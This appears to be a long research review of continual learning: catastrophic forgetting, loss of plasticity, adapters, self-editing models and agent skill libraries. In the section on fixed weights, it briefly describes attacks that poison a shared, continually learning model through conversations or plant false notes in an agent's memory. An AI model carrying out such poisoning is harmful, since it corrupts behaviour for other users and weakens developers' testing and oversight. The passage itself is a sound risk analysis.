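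| Method | Pair known | First or second, pair unknown | Any of ten digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training, one pair at a time | 84.3 | 60.1 | 19.9 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 99.1 | 63.0 | 20.6 |
| Replay of 100 stored images per digit | 99.0 | 93.8 | 88.8 |
| A separate small network for each pair | 99.6 | not possible | not possible |
| Training on all pairs together | 99.7 | 98.6 | 98.2 |

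When the network was told which pair a digit came from, elastic weight consolidation almost eliminated forgetting. In the hardest test it scored about 20%, hardly better than plain training and what a network would get if it recognised only the last two digits it had learned. This is probably because the network never saw digits from different pairs together. If it learned 0 and 1 first and 2 and 3 afterwards, remembering the first pair perfectly would still not teach it to tell a 1 from a 2. Replay lets the network make that comparison during training.

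Replay's advantage shrank on more complicated pictures. The same researchers divided 100 kinds of object into ten groups. When the network had to choose among all 100, replay scored 37.6%, compared with 49.8% for training on everything together and 8.2% for elastic weight consolidation. Replaying pictures from a generative model scored only 9.7%, down from 90.4% on the ten digits, so generated pictures are useful only if they imitate the old data well enough.

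When the network was given the group, most of the methods did worse than giving each group its own small network. They prevented much of the forgetting but gained little from what the groups had in common. Doing well on a test of forgetting therefore doesn't show that earlier skills help the system learn later ones, as self-improvement would require.

Bell and colleagues note that recent benchmarks for large models often identify the task or make its identity irrelevant, whereas a deployed system may have to detect a new task without being told. An assistant that handles a firm's tax returns and its advertising can usually distinguish the two, but it would have much more difficulty detecting that a customer's question falls under a rule that changed last month.

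These results largely refute the strong reading of premise 3. A network, whether or not it is trained with rewards, can learn new tasks without losing old ones if it keeps training on both, and the Atari agent retained several games even with a limited memory. The modest reading correctly describes what happens when developers simply continue training on new data. Preventing forgetting takes storage, computation or extra weights, and the amount needed grows with the number of things the system has to remember.

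### Fast and slow memory in the brain

Several of these remedies come from ideas about the brain. In 1995, James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly published an influential theory that people avoid catastrophic forgetting because they have two memory systems. The hippocampus, a small structure deep in the brain, stores new events quickly. The neocortex, the brain's large outer layer, changes slowly and picks up what many events have in common. The hippocampus replays recent memories to the neocortex, which can then absorb them gradually without overwriting older knowledge.

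Replay in artificial networks resembles this process. In the late 1990s, researchers built pairs of networks, one for new learning and one for long-term storage. The two networks exchanged information using Robins's random examples, and the pairs forgot gradually. Hinton and David Plaut had earlier given each connection two weights, a fast one that changed quickly and soon decayed, and a slow one.

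Elastic weight consolidation is based on a different biological process. When a mouse learns a skill, some of the connections between its brain cells grow and stay enlarged for months, even while it learns other things. When experimenters selectively shrank those connections, the mouse lost the skill. Kirkpatrick and colleagues designed their penalty to protect important weights in a similar way.

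Brains can have this problem too. French describes rats that learned to expect food after 40 seconds and then after 8 seconds. When the delay went back to 40 seconds, they took as long to adjust as they had before, as if they had forgotten the first lesson. Rats that had learned both delays together could switch between them quickly. *Catastrophic Interference in Human Motor Learning* (1995) reports the same problem in people learning movements, but only under some conditions, which suggests that a new movement needs time to become secure.

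Neural networks learn best when training mixes tasks, but in experiments that van de Ven and colleagues cite, people did better when they practised one task at a time. The two-memory theory alone doesn't obviously explain this difference, so copying the brain's general arrangement may not be enough to copy its results.

Google's Nested Learning, a design from November 2025, again combines layers that change quickly with layers that change slowly. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer (*Teaching AI to learn*) that the idea already existed and probably makes a model "forget a little bit less". Liu's larger objection was that people still have to prepare the data and decide which parts of the model change and when.

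### Losing the ability to learn

A network can also suffer from loss of plasticity, a decline in its ability to learn anything new after long training. This could happen even to a network that forgot nothing and still performed well on old tasks.

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each task was to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses. The 1,000 kinds they used make about half a million possible pairs. For each pair, they trained the network on 1,200 images, going through them 250 times, and tested it on 200 others before moving on to the next pair. They never tested it on old pairs, so forgetting could not lower its score. The tasks also got no harder on average, so a falling score meant the network was learning less well.

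On early tasks the network answered up to 88% of the test questions correctly. By the 2,000th task it did about as well as a linear network, which has no intermediate layers and can learn only simple distinctions, and with some settings it did worse. An earlier version of the study, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), reported a fall from 89% to 77%. Guessing would score 50%, so the network could still learn, but its many layers no longer gave it an advantage.

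In a second experiment, a network learned to recognise 100 kinds of object, with five new kinds added at a time. It also kept training on all the old kinds, which is the most complete form of replay. At first it did better than a network retrained from scratch at each stage, but it began to fall behind after 40 kinds, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower. So even when replay prevents forgetting, a network can still learn less well than a new one.

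Reinforcement learning produced the most severe failure. A simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", earned reward for moving forward efficiently. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every attempt. Although the task stayed the same, the training data kept shifting, because a reinforcement learner's own behaviour changes the situations it meets.

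Many units in these networks had become dormant, meaning they were almost never active. A common type of unit outputs zero whenever the sum of its inputs is negative. If that happens for every example, the slope for each of its weights is also zero, and gradient descent can't make it active again. Other units had become too similar to one another to be much use. The weights had also often grown large, which can make them slow to change.

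Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps replacing the least useful units. For each unit, the program regularly computes

contribution = size of the unit's output × total size of its outgoing weights

and keeps a running average. A unit with an output of 0.1 and outgoing weights of 0.2 and −0.3, for example, contributes 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Every so often the program picks the unit with the lowest average and gives it new random incoming weights. It sets the outgoing weights to zero, so that the replacement doesn't disturb what the network already does, and protects the new unit for a while so that it has time to become useful. In the experiment with 100 kinds of object, the last layer had 512 units and the program replaced one of them about every 200 steps.

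This was enough to remove the loss of plasticity in both image experiments. With a small penalty on large weights added, the ant kept improving throughout its 50 million steps. Such a penalty also worked well by itself on the pairs of photographs, where the network was still improving after 5,000 tasks. Sutton was one of the researchers, and these results partly support his optimism about continual learning. However, they come from small networks and provide little evidence about retaining old skills.

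Later work has refined the remedy but has not settled the cause. *Reinitializing weights vs units for maintaining plasticity in neural networks* (2025) found that resetting individual weights worked in a wider variety of settings than resetting whole units. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) reports that a change in the curvature of the loss comes before the decline, and proposes two penalties to prevent it.

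### Do larger models keep their plasticity?

Language models are far bigger than the networks in those experiments. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models of eight sizes, from 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting those that represent the vocabulary. They trained each model on 5 billion tokens of English, then the same amount of Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian, and then repeated the cycle with new text. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese and measured how quickly its loss fell. They then discarded the copy, so every test measured how well the model could learn a language it had never been trained on.

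At first, experience with other languages helped most of the models to learn Vietnamese, but eventually every model began to learn it more slowly. The two smallest slowed from the second cycle onwards, while a model with 83 million weights slowed only after the seventh. The changes were small, and none of the models came close to collapsing as the ant did. At its best, the largest model's average loss while learning Vietnamese was a little more than 1.5% lower than after the first cycle, and it later rose by a similar amount.

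The three smallest models also lost plasticity when the researchers mixed all eight languages together from the start, so abrupt changes of task can't be the whole cause. Dormant units can't be the whole cause either. In a model with 53 million weights, more than 95% of the units in one layer went dormant, but a model with 12 million weights kept getting worse even though its share of dormant units did not rise.

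A simple formula fits the point at which the decline began:

number of 5-billion-token tasks = 0.000013 × (number of weights)^0.83

Doubling the number of weights multiplies the number of training tokens before the decline by about 1.8. With the exact exponent, 0.8269, the formula predicts a decline after 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with a billion weights and after about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. Both predictions fit earlier work by Springer and colleagues, who found that models with a billion weights became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens of pretraining, but saw no consistent effect at 2 trillion in models with 7 billion.

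If the formula holds for larger models, the smallest Llama 3.1 model, with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training, had already begun to lose its ability to learn when Meta released it. A model with a trillion weights would reach that point after about 540 trillion tokens, more than the estimated 300 trillion in the usable stock of public text. This second figure is only a rough guide, because such a model is 3,000 times larger than any in the experiment. It suggests that developers of the largest models could finish pretraining before the problem appears, but that a model that kept learning from its own experience for years might still encounter it.

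## Can language models keep learning after they are deployed?

Further training can erase far more from a pretrained language model than from the small network that lost the arithmetic it had learned. Developers who want a released model to keep learning can either change its weights and try to limit this loss, or leave the weights unchanged and supply new information through the model's input.

### How much large models forget

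In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) taught 1,000 trivia facts, one at a time, to a model with 1.3 billion weights. They used a batch of 64 paraphrases to teach each fact. When training could change every weight, the model's score on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of general-knowledge questions, fell by 89%.

Models handle such repetitive data poorly, but many uses of continual learning would supply it, such as when a user mentions a preference in a single message. In a second experiment, the model learned from 1,824 passages of Wikipedia, each rewritten in several ways. With ordinary training, it learned this more varied material much better, though it still forgot a lot. Stronger updates generally made the model learn more and forget more, until they damaged it so badly that it did worse on the new facts as well.

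Evidence conflicts on whether larger models forget less. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) cites several studies in which larger models and more pretraining reduced forgetting, while Transformer mentions evidence that larger language models may forget more. Part of the conflict could come from how researchers measure forgetting. A model whose score falls from 80% to 60% loses twice as many points as one whose score falls from 40% to 30%, but both lose a quarter of their original score.

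### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Shenfeld and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with supervised training, in which a model learns to reproduce answers from an outside source. They used both methods to teach a language model with 3 billion weights mathematics, chemistry and software tool use, and to teach a robot model to pick up a can. In reinforcement learning, the reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no penalty for differing from the original model.

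They trained dozens of versions with different settings to compare versions that were equally good at the new task. Then they tested old skills, such as common sense, following instructions and programming, or, for the robot, opening and closing drawers. With reinforcement learning, scores on the old skills hardly changed as the new skill improved. Models given supervised training reached the same level only by losing old skills. The difference was greatest in mathematics, where even a small gain from supervised training came with a sharp loss of old skills.

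To find out why, the researchers looked for something that would predict how much a model forgot. The best predictor was how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from those of the original model. One standard measure of this distance, called KL divergence, is

distance = sum over all answers of new probability × log(new probability / old probability)

A small experiment with handwritten digits shows how two equally good solutions can lie at different distances. The network had to tell even digits from odd ones, and any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image. Suppose that before training, it labels a certain even image "4" with probability 0.6, "8" with probability 0.2, and something odd the rest of the time. Reinforcement learning can remove the odd labels and keep the others in proportion, which gives 0.75 and 0.25. The distance is then

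0.75 × log(0.75 / 0.6) + 0.25 × log(0.25 / 0.2) ≈ 0.22

If a supervised training set happens to label such images "8", the network learns to answer "8" every time. This answer is just as correct, but the distance is log(1 / 0.2), or about 1.61.

The network in this experiment had also learned to recognise clothes, and the researchers measured how much of that it forgot while training only on digits. The distance above accounted for 93% of the variation in forgetting, and a version that swaps the old and new probabilities accounted for 96%. Changes in the weights accounted for at most 58%, even when the researchers counted important weights more heavily, as elastic weight consolidation does. In the language models, the distance accounted for 71%.

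The reward itself did not protect old skills. When supervised training used labels chosen to keep the distance as small as possible, the digit network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. Lai and colleagues had also found that models forget less with reinforcement learning, but thought this was because they learn from wrong answers as well as right ones. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this by training a model only on its own correct answers, and it forgot about as little as with full reinforcement learning. A model trained on right and wrong answers from outside sources forgot about as much as with supervised training. The difference came from whether the model learned from answers it had written itself.

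Reward-based training did the least damage, which counts against premise 3, the premise about systems that learn from reward. However, each experiment added only one new task, and nobody has shown that the pattern holds for the largest models or over a long series of tasks. Reward-based training also keeps the model close to the original, which limits what it can teach. A model is very unlikely to guess the name of a new colleague or the terms of a contract signed yesterday, so facts like these have to come from outside the model.

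### Changing only a few weights

The most popular way to add outside information cheaply is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It freezes the original weights and trains two small matrices, A and B, whose product it adds to a large one:

new matrix = old matrix + scale × B × A

One of the large matrices in Lin and colleagues' model has 2,048 rows and 8,192 columns, or 16,777,216 weights. With LoRA at rank 32, B has 2,048 × 32 = 65,536 weights and A has 32 × 8,192 = 262,144. Training therefore adjusts 327,680 weights, about 2% of the number in the full matrix.

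The two small matrices form an adapter. A developer can keep several adapters for one model, and removing an adapter restores the original model exactly. Transformer compares an adapter to a sticky note with recipe changes in a cookbook, and adds that no reasonable number of notes would turn the cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual. Google already lets business customers adapt its Gemini models this way.

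While an adapter is in place, though, it affects everything the model does. When Lin and colleagues taught their model the 1,000 facts with LoRA, its score on the older questions fell by 71%, not much better than the 89% drop after full training. They cite earlier work showing that a model trained with LoRA forgets less than a fully trained one but also learns less.

Their own method limits each change to the weights that the new fact uses most. They replaced one layer of the model with a memory of a million slots, each holding 1,024 numbers. For each token, the model looks up only a small number of slots, so most of the memory plays no part in any one answer. Some slots are useful for nearly everything, such as those that help with grammar, and changing these would do widespread harm. The program therefore scores each slot like this:

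score = share of lookups for the new fact × log(1,001 / (number of background batches that used the slot + 1))

The background is 1,000 batches of ordinary pretraining text. The logarithm is about 0.001 for a slot that appeared in 999 of them and about 4.6 for a slot that appeared in only 9. The rarer slot therefore scores about 4,600 times higher when both are used equally for the new fact. Training then changes only the 500 slots with the highest scores.

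With this method, the model learned more of the new facts than with full training or LoRA, and its score on the older questions fell by only 11%. The slots alone weren't enough, since training every slot that the new facts used still caused considerable forgetting. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) added similar memory layers to pretrained models. These models also learned quickly with little forgetting, while full training taught them little and severely damaged their mathematical reasoning. But a thousand facts are few for a million slots, and learning all day from millions of people would be a much harder test of the method.

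Google's researchers tried changing how often weights change instead of how many change. Their Titans design runs a small memory network beside a frozen main model, and the memory updates its own weights when the input differs from its prediction. *Nested Learning* (2025) extends the idea to a series of memory levels that update at different rates. If one level updates after every passage and another after every hundred, a thousand passages will change the fast level a thousand times and the slow one only ten, so the slow level should retain more of what it learned earlier.

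Hope, the model built on this design, beat standard transformers on several benchmarks of language and memory. According to Transformer, these benchmarks showed better retention but did not test whether the model could learn new skills in real settings. Hope had at most 1.3 billion weights, and the roboticist Chris Paxton thought it still "far from use on anything more than toy tasks." When an investor asked the lead author, Ali Behrouz, whether the design might be enough for continual learning, he said it might be, but that he doubted it.

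### Models that write their own study material

A student who wants to remember a textbook usually does more than read it again. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, trained a model to prepare its own study material in a method called SEAL:

1. The model reads a short passage and writes a list of statements that follow from it.
2. A LoRA update trains the model on those statements.
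3. The updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The program tries five lists for each passage and trains the model to write lists like the one that led to the best answers.

For example, if a passage gives the year a bridge opened and the year its designer died, the model might write that the designer never saw it open. The table shows the percentage of questions that a 7-billion-weight model answered correctly without access to the passages, after learning either one passage or 200 together.

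| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| The passage and the model's own statements, before SEAL training | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| The passage and statements by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| SEAL | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the passage alone taught the model almost nothing it could use. After two rounds of practice at writing study material, the model did slightly better when trained on its own material than on material from GPT-4.1, a much stronger model. This result counts against premise 3. It also counts against premise 2, because the model improved the data it learned from.

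The reward still depended on questions and answers that people supplied for each passage. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions while the passage is still in view. Practice is also slow, because testing each list means training a model and examining it, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. Two rounds of 50 passages, with five lists per passage, would take four to six hours if the tests ran one after another. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that a model could in principle write any program for changing itself, but in SEAL it chooses only the training data and some settings, and people fix the rest of the procedure.

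SEAL also doesn't prevent forgetting. When the model learned a series of passages one after another, its scores on the earlier ones gradually declined, though they didn't collapse. This probably doesn't contradict the finding that models forget less when they learn from their own answers, because the model wrote its statements with the passage in its prompt. Without the passage, it might have given the same statements almost no probability, so learning them could still change the model a lot.

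### Turning documents into weights

SEAL has to retrain the model for each new passage. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a second network, called a hypernetwork, which reads a document and produces a LoRA adapter in less than a second. The researchers, most of them at the Tokyo company Sakana AI, trained the hypernetwork on many documents to produce, for each one, an adapter that makes the model answer questions as if the document were still in its input.

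On questions about short passages, the model with an adapter achieved 82.5% of the score it got with the passage in its input. In another test, the researchers hid a four-digit number in a long stretch of irrelevant text. The model can read only about 8,000 tokens at once, but with adapters it found the number almost every time in texts of up to 40,000 tokens. The hypernetwork had trained for this task on texts of no more than 256 tokens. For a text of 128,000 tokens, answering from the adapter took less than 50 megabytes of extra memory, compared with more than 12 gigabytes for reading the text directly.

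By October 2026 researchers had applied the approach to much larger models. *Internalizer* (2026) describes a hypernetwork that turns documents into adapters for DeepSeek v4 Flash, which has 284 billion weights. When given the beginning of a document, the model predicted the next token correctly 84.9% of the time with that document's adapter, about 22 percentage points more than without it. This shows that the adapter stored much of the text, but not that the model could do harder things with it, such as applying a contract to a dispute. *vSFT* (2026) uses a hypernetwork to update an agent's weights repeatedly while it works, in response to a supervisor's comments.

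Converting one document into an adapter falls far short of learning over a lifetime. Charakorn and colleagues' adapters grow with document length because the hypernetwork processes a long text in pieces and joins the results. A text of 80,000 tokens would need ten times the rank of one with 8,000. Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Merger*, point out that storing a separate adapter for every document can become unsustainable as documents keep arriving, and propose merging them. Until the adapters are merged, the system also has to select the right one for each question, a problem shared by networks with separate weights for each task.

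### A model that edits itself

A Polish news article, Benchmark.pl's *AI potrafi poprawić samą siebie. To może zmienić przyszłość sztucznej inteligencji* (5 December 2026), describes an open language model that analyses its own errors and changes its own parameters. The article is almost certainly based on *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026), which appeared two weeks earlier.

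Fan and colleagues gave Qwen3.5, an open model with 27 billion weights, access to a copy of those weights and its marked answers to practice math problems. The model could write programs to read and change the copy, and had 20 chances to run the copy or examine its internal activity. The software blocked gradient descent, so the model had to choose every change by reasoning. It found that many of its answers never finished, including one that repeated the same sentence 549 times before reaching the length limit.

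In its most successful session, the model raised one type of setting by 0.5 in every layer of a certain kind. Fewer answers then ran out of space, and its accuracy on 490 new problems rose from 57.2% to 63.8%. In another task, the researchers overwrote part of one matrix in a copy of the model with random numbers, and the copy could no longer solve any problems. Told only that some values were corrupt, the model found the matrix and reduced the extreme values. The repaired copy solved 33.0% of the test problems, compared with 58.5% for an undamaged one. Smaller models in the same family either made no edit or made edits that broke them.

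The system did improve its own weights without a person choosing the change, but this is weaker evidence of continual learning. Fan and colleagues report that accuracy rose and never fell over eight sessions, but every session began from the original weights and each edit replaced the last, so the gains didn't build on one another. In five of the eight sessions, the model chose not to submit an edit. The best edit also seems to have helped the model finish reasoning it could already do, rather than giving it new knowledge.

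A stronger model can make larger changes to a weaker one. Franzen (2026), in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'*, reports that MIT researchers had GPT-6 Astra edit a Qwen model with 0.8 billion weights. The edit changed only about 130,000 weights (0.016%) but raised the Qwen model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%.

### Long inputs, notes and retrieval

Most of what users experience as a model's memory doesn't involve changing its weights. The simplest method is to put everything relevant into the input. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could already take in about 2 million tokens, which Transformer equates to 25 novels. If there is more material than that, or processing it all would cost too much, the scaffolding can store documents and past conversations in a database and fetch the parts that seem relevant. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, and chatbots use it when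 they search the web. An agent can also write notes for itself, like the database note in the earlier example.

These methods preserve some things better than weights do. A stored document keeps its exact wording and date, and a user can check it, correct it or delete it. Adding a document leaves the model's other knowledge intact. The model in the SEAL experiment could understand the passages well when they were in its input, but even after SEAL training it answered fewer than half the questions without them.

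Long inputs take a lot of computation, however. A standard transformer compares each token with the others, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the input's length. An input of 128,000 tokens is 16 times longer than one of 8,000 but requires 256 times as many comparisons. Charakorn and colleagues also note that the quality of a model's answers typically falls as the input gets longer.

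Retrieval keeps the input short, but the search has to find the right item. Suppose an assistant has a note that a client is allergic to nuts, stored under the client's name. If someone asks it to plan a meal for Thursday's guests, who include the client, a search for "Thursday" and "meal" may miss the note, and nothing in the results will show that it is missing.

Some skills are also hard to put into words. After a few weeks, a pharmacist may be able to read a doctor's bad handwriting, but couldn't write instructions that would let a colleague read it straight away. Zweiger and colleagues' second experiment suggests that models have a similar limitation. They gave a small model a few solved examples of a visual puzzle and asked it to solve another of the same type. With the examples only in its input, it solved none of the test puzzles. When it could also choose how to train itself on the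 examples, 72.5% of its attempts led to a correct solution. The comparison favours training, because the researchers kept only puzzles that the model could solve with the right training. But it shows that changing the weights can achieve something that reading the same examples can't, at least in a small model.

A larger model might need only to read the examples. Much of the disagreement about continual learning is over how far this goes.

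### Which predictions held?

In June 2025 Dwarkesh Patel called language models' inability to learn continually a "huge huge problem" and did not expect anyone to solve it within the next few years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now heads Safe Superintelligence, later agreed that it was a major obstacle. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more hopeful, saying in August 2025 that there was some evidence the problem was "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026.

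Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, considered the question a distraction. Lambert thought companies only had to keep scaling their systems to get something "indistinguishable from how humans do it". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued more cautiously that models could transform society even if they never learned continually.

Sutton and Javed would reject Lambert's claim on principle. According to Sequoia Capital, they hold that the world is far more complex than any system that tries to understand it. On this view, even a very large model has only approximate knowledge, which it must keep correcting for the situation it is in. This is a good argument for continuing to learn, but not necessarily for changing weights, since a new document in the input can also correct that knowledge.

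Bing Liu has broader doubts. He thinks a system that learned as people do would have to collect training data from its own experience, work out what problem it was trying to solve, and learn new things without overwriting what it already knew. Nearly all the methods described here address only the last requirement.

By late 2026 the typical commercial model still didn't learn in this sense. In November, Fan and colleagues described fixed weights as standard practice, and even the Cursor models learn only in batches. That month, Patel said the learning abilities that models lack "do in fact impair their productivity".

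Patel's prediction has therefore held so far. With less than four weeks of 2026 left, Douglas's prediction has not come true, unless long inputs and notes count as a satisfying solution. The word "satisfying" is vague enough to allow that, but most researchers don't use "continual learning" to mean rereading notes at the start of each session. Amodei gave no date, and this year's progress on reducing forgetting and on turning documents into weights gives his remark some support.

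Lambert's view has partly held up. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem used messages to pass on what they found, although OpenAI replaced their model partway through. Achievements like this show how much a system can do without learning continually, as Mowshowitz argued, but not that it learns a job as a person does. Patel's position now combines both ideas. In November 2026 Patel brought forward the expected arrival of superintelligence to 2030 at the latest, while still thinking that models lack basic learning abilities.

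### Why companies may prefer fixed weights

A company that could update its models live might still choose not to. An attacker who gets a fixed model to behave in racist or dangerous ways has to start again in the next conversation. If the model learned from every conversation and everyone shared the same weights, the attack could also change how it behaves for other users. Even well-meaning users could do harm, since enough small updates might make the model forget its original training. Giving each user a separate adapter would limit the harm to that user, but the company would then be responsible for millions of slightly different models.

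Testing would also become harder. Developers test a model before its release, assuming customers will get the same model. The computer scientist Yejin Choi warned at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that once a model keeps learning, "all the safety tests that we did previously may not be valid anymore." Liu adds that if several parts of a system learn at once, it is hard to tell which part caused a mistake. Updating in batches avoids some of these problems, because the company can test each new version and go back to the old one if something is wrong.

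Lambert worries about the companies themselves. Social media feeds already adapt continuously to each user, and Lambert expects that a chatbot that did the same would serve its owner's commercial interests in similar ways. A memory made of notes also carries some of these risks, because an attacker may be able to plant a false note. But a person can read the note and delete it, which nobody can yet do reliably with a belief stored across billions of weights.

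## Can learned skills be stored as parts and reused to learn more?

The second half of premise 3 in the sceptics' argument is that a system can't build on old skills to learn more, because new learning destroys them. Keeping a skill is useful in itself, but only reuse would let gains compound. Suppose a system needs 100 hours to learn a skill from scratch, and each skill it has kept cuts the time for the next one by 10%. It learns its tenth skill in 39 hours, and all ten in 651. A system that overwrites each skill when it learns the next spends 1,000 hours on the same ten and keeps only the last.

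### Reuse inside the weights

Progressive networks prevent forgetting by freezing old weights, and they also let new skills use old ones. In *Progressive Neural Networks* (2016), Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave each task its own small network, called a column. A new task's column receives the ordinary input and the outputs of units in all the earlier columns. If the first column has learned to detect a moving ball, the second can use that detector without changing it. In 8 of 12 tests on Atari games, a network connected to earlier columns did better on a new game than one that started from scratch, and in two it did worse.

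The drawback is that the network grows faster than the number of tasks. A network with k tasks has k columns and k(k − 1)/2 sets of connections between pairs of columns. If each column and set of connections had the same number of weights, 10 tasks would take 10 + 45 = 55 of these blocks of weights, and 100 tasks would take 100 + 4,950 = 5,050.

A newer method for robots carries over much less. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a review of robots that learn from experience, describes a system called ACCRUE that passes small networks from each task to the next. This cut a real robot's training time on later tasks by 31% to 68.5%. The series of tasks was short, but this is a direct measurement of old learning speeding up new learning, which premise 3 rules out.

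Developers can also train copies of one model on different tasks and merge them afterwards. The simplest way is to add every copy's weight changes to the shared starting weights. In the two-weight model from earlier, both weights start at 0. One copy learns to answer 3 to the inputs (1, 0) and ends with weights (3, 0). Another learns to answer 5 to the inputs (0, 1) and ends with (0, 5). The merged weights, (3, 5), give the right answer on both tasks, because each task uses a different weight. But a copy that learns to answer 2 to the inputs (1, 1) uses both weights and ends with (1, 1). Merging it with the first copy gives (4, 1), which answers 4 instead of 3 to (1, 0) and 5 instead of 2 to (1, 1).

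Changes interfere less in a large model. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) merged image models in this way. Merged pairs kept about 99% of the separate models' accuracy, and a merger of all eight kept about 91%. Luo and colleagues mention a related result with robots: blending a model's new weights with its original ones let it learn a new task and keep its general abilities. Merging fits several skills into a model of the original size. These tests measured whether the model kept its skills, but not whether those skills helped it learn anything else.

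### Combining known functions

In 2025, Yuan, Chen and colleagues tested that more directly in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They taught a language model simple operations on strings of letters. One might reverse a string and another add a letter to the end. The operations had meaningless names, so the model could not guess what they did. Once it knew each operation separately, they used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers to problems that applied one operation to the result of another, without showing the model the definitions again.

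After this training, the model could work out pairs of operations it had never practised. It could also handle chains of three or more operations, longer than any in this training, although its accuracy fell as the chains grew. A model that imitated correct solutions to the same training problems gained much less, and a model that practised only single operations did not learn to combine them. The skill also carried over to a different kind of problem, as long as the model already knew the basic operations the new problem required.

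In Qu's experiment with strings of digits, two of the three models needed worked examples before they could learn to combine operations from reward. But when a model finds a few correct combinations, reinforcement learning can evidently build new skills from old ones within a single set of weights. The clearest demonstrations so far use operations that take one line to define.

### Libraries of programs and instructions

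Skills can be stored outside a model's weights. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) sorts self-improving agents by what they change: the weights, the instructions in the input, a memory, a collection of skills, or the program that runs the model. A skill saved in a file is unaffected by training on a new task, which can overwrite the weights.

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), an early example, used GPT-4 to play Minecraft, a video game about gathering materials and building things. Whenever the agent managed something new, such as making a pickaxe, it saved the program and a description of it in a library. Later it searched the descriptions for useful programs and called them from new ones, much as a reinforcement learner uses options. It found 3.3 times as many kinds of item as earlier agents, and without the library its progress levelled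 off.

Voyager accumulated skills, but the way it acquired them did not change. Its developers wrote the procedure for choosing tasks, checking results and saving programs, and Voyager never altered it. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) makes this point about a group of such systems, which never rewrite the procedures by which they improve.

Agents now often keep skills as written instructions, sometimes with scripts attached. *SkillsBench* (2026) compared agents on the same tasks with no skills, with skills written by people, and with skills the model wrote for itself before starting. The human-written skills raised the average success rate by 16.2 percentage points, while the models' own skills brought no benefit on average. The models could follow good instructions but could not reliably write them just by thinking about a task beforehand.

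Practice with feedback seems to make the difference. In *Recursa* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), models learned to answer questions about an invented law firm's files, 9,288 documents on 266 matters. Each model first read the files, set itself practice questions and wrote 14 skills. It then worked through 150 training questions, looked for the causes of its mistakes, edited its instructions and skills, and kept the edits that fixed failures without causing new ones. Several copies worked on different topics in parallel and merged what they had learned, all without changing the weights. The table shows the percentage of 100 unseen questions for which the answer met every marking criterion.

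| Stage | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Qwen3.8-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 30 | 35 |
| After reading and self-set practice | 33 | 34 |
| Round 1 on training questions | 48 | 46 |
| Round 2 | 55 | 43 |
| Round 3 | 43 | 46 |
| Round 4 | 52 | 39 |
| Round 5 | 48 | 40 |

Reading and self-set practice made the DeepSeek model about a fifth to a quarter cheaper to run but hardly improved either model's answers, which fits the *SkillsBench* result. The training questions helped a great deal. For example, one question asked for the latest signed deal with a "no-shop" clause, which stops a seller from looking for other buyers. Before training, the Qwen model accepted only clauses headed "no-shop". Afterwards, it also searched for "Exclusivity" and "No Solicitation" and found a later deal.

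Zhu and colleagues' claim that the system learns without human experts or a stronger teacher is true of the edits, but the marking criteria came with the benchmark, and another model, Qwen3.8-Max, applied them. The headline results of 55% and 46% are each model's best score on the test questions from any round. With 100 questions, chance can easily move a score by five points, so the rises and falls after the first round may mean little. They show no sign that each round made the next one more productive.

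A growing collection of files can make an agent worse at what it used to do well, even though the files don't decay. *SelfImprove-Bench* (Xu, Yang et al., 2026) tested three methods on six games. One method kept a playbook of notes, one revised the agent's prompts and tools, and one edited its code. The agent improved on new instances of the same difficulty in 16 of the 18 combinations of method and game. But in 8 of the 18, it scored lower on replayed instances than it had the first time. Some of these drops were tiny, though in one case the average score fell from 0.903 to 0.728. Presumably, a later instruction can contradict an earlier one or lead the model to apply the wrong one.

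Skills also carried over unevenly between games. Practice at one game that mainly tests reasoning made all three agents better at another such game, but practice at the second made them worse at the first. Luo and colleagues describe a similar result in Minecraft, where experience with related tasks lowered an agent's success at making stone tools from 15% to 5%.

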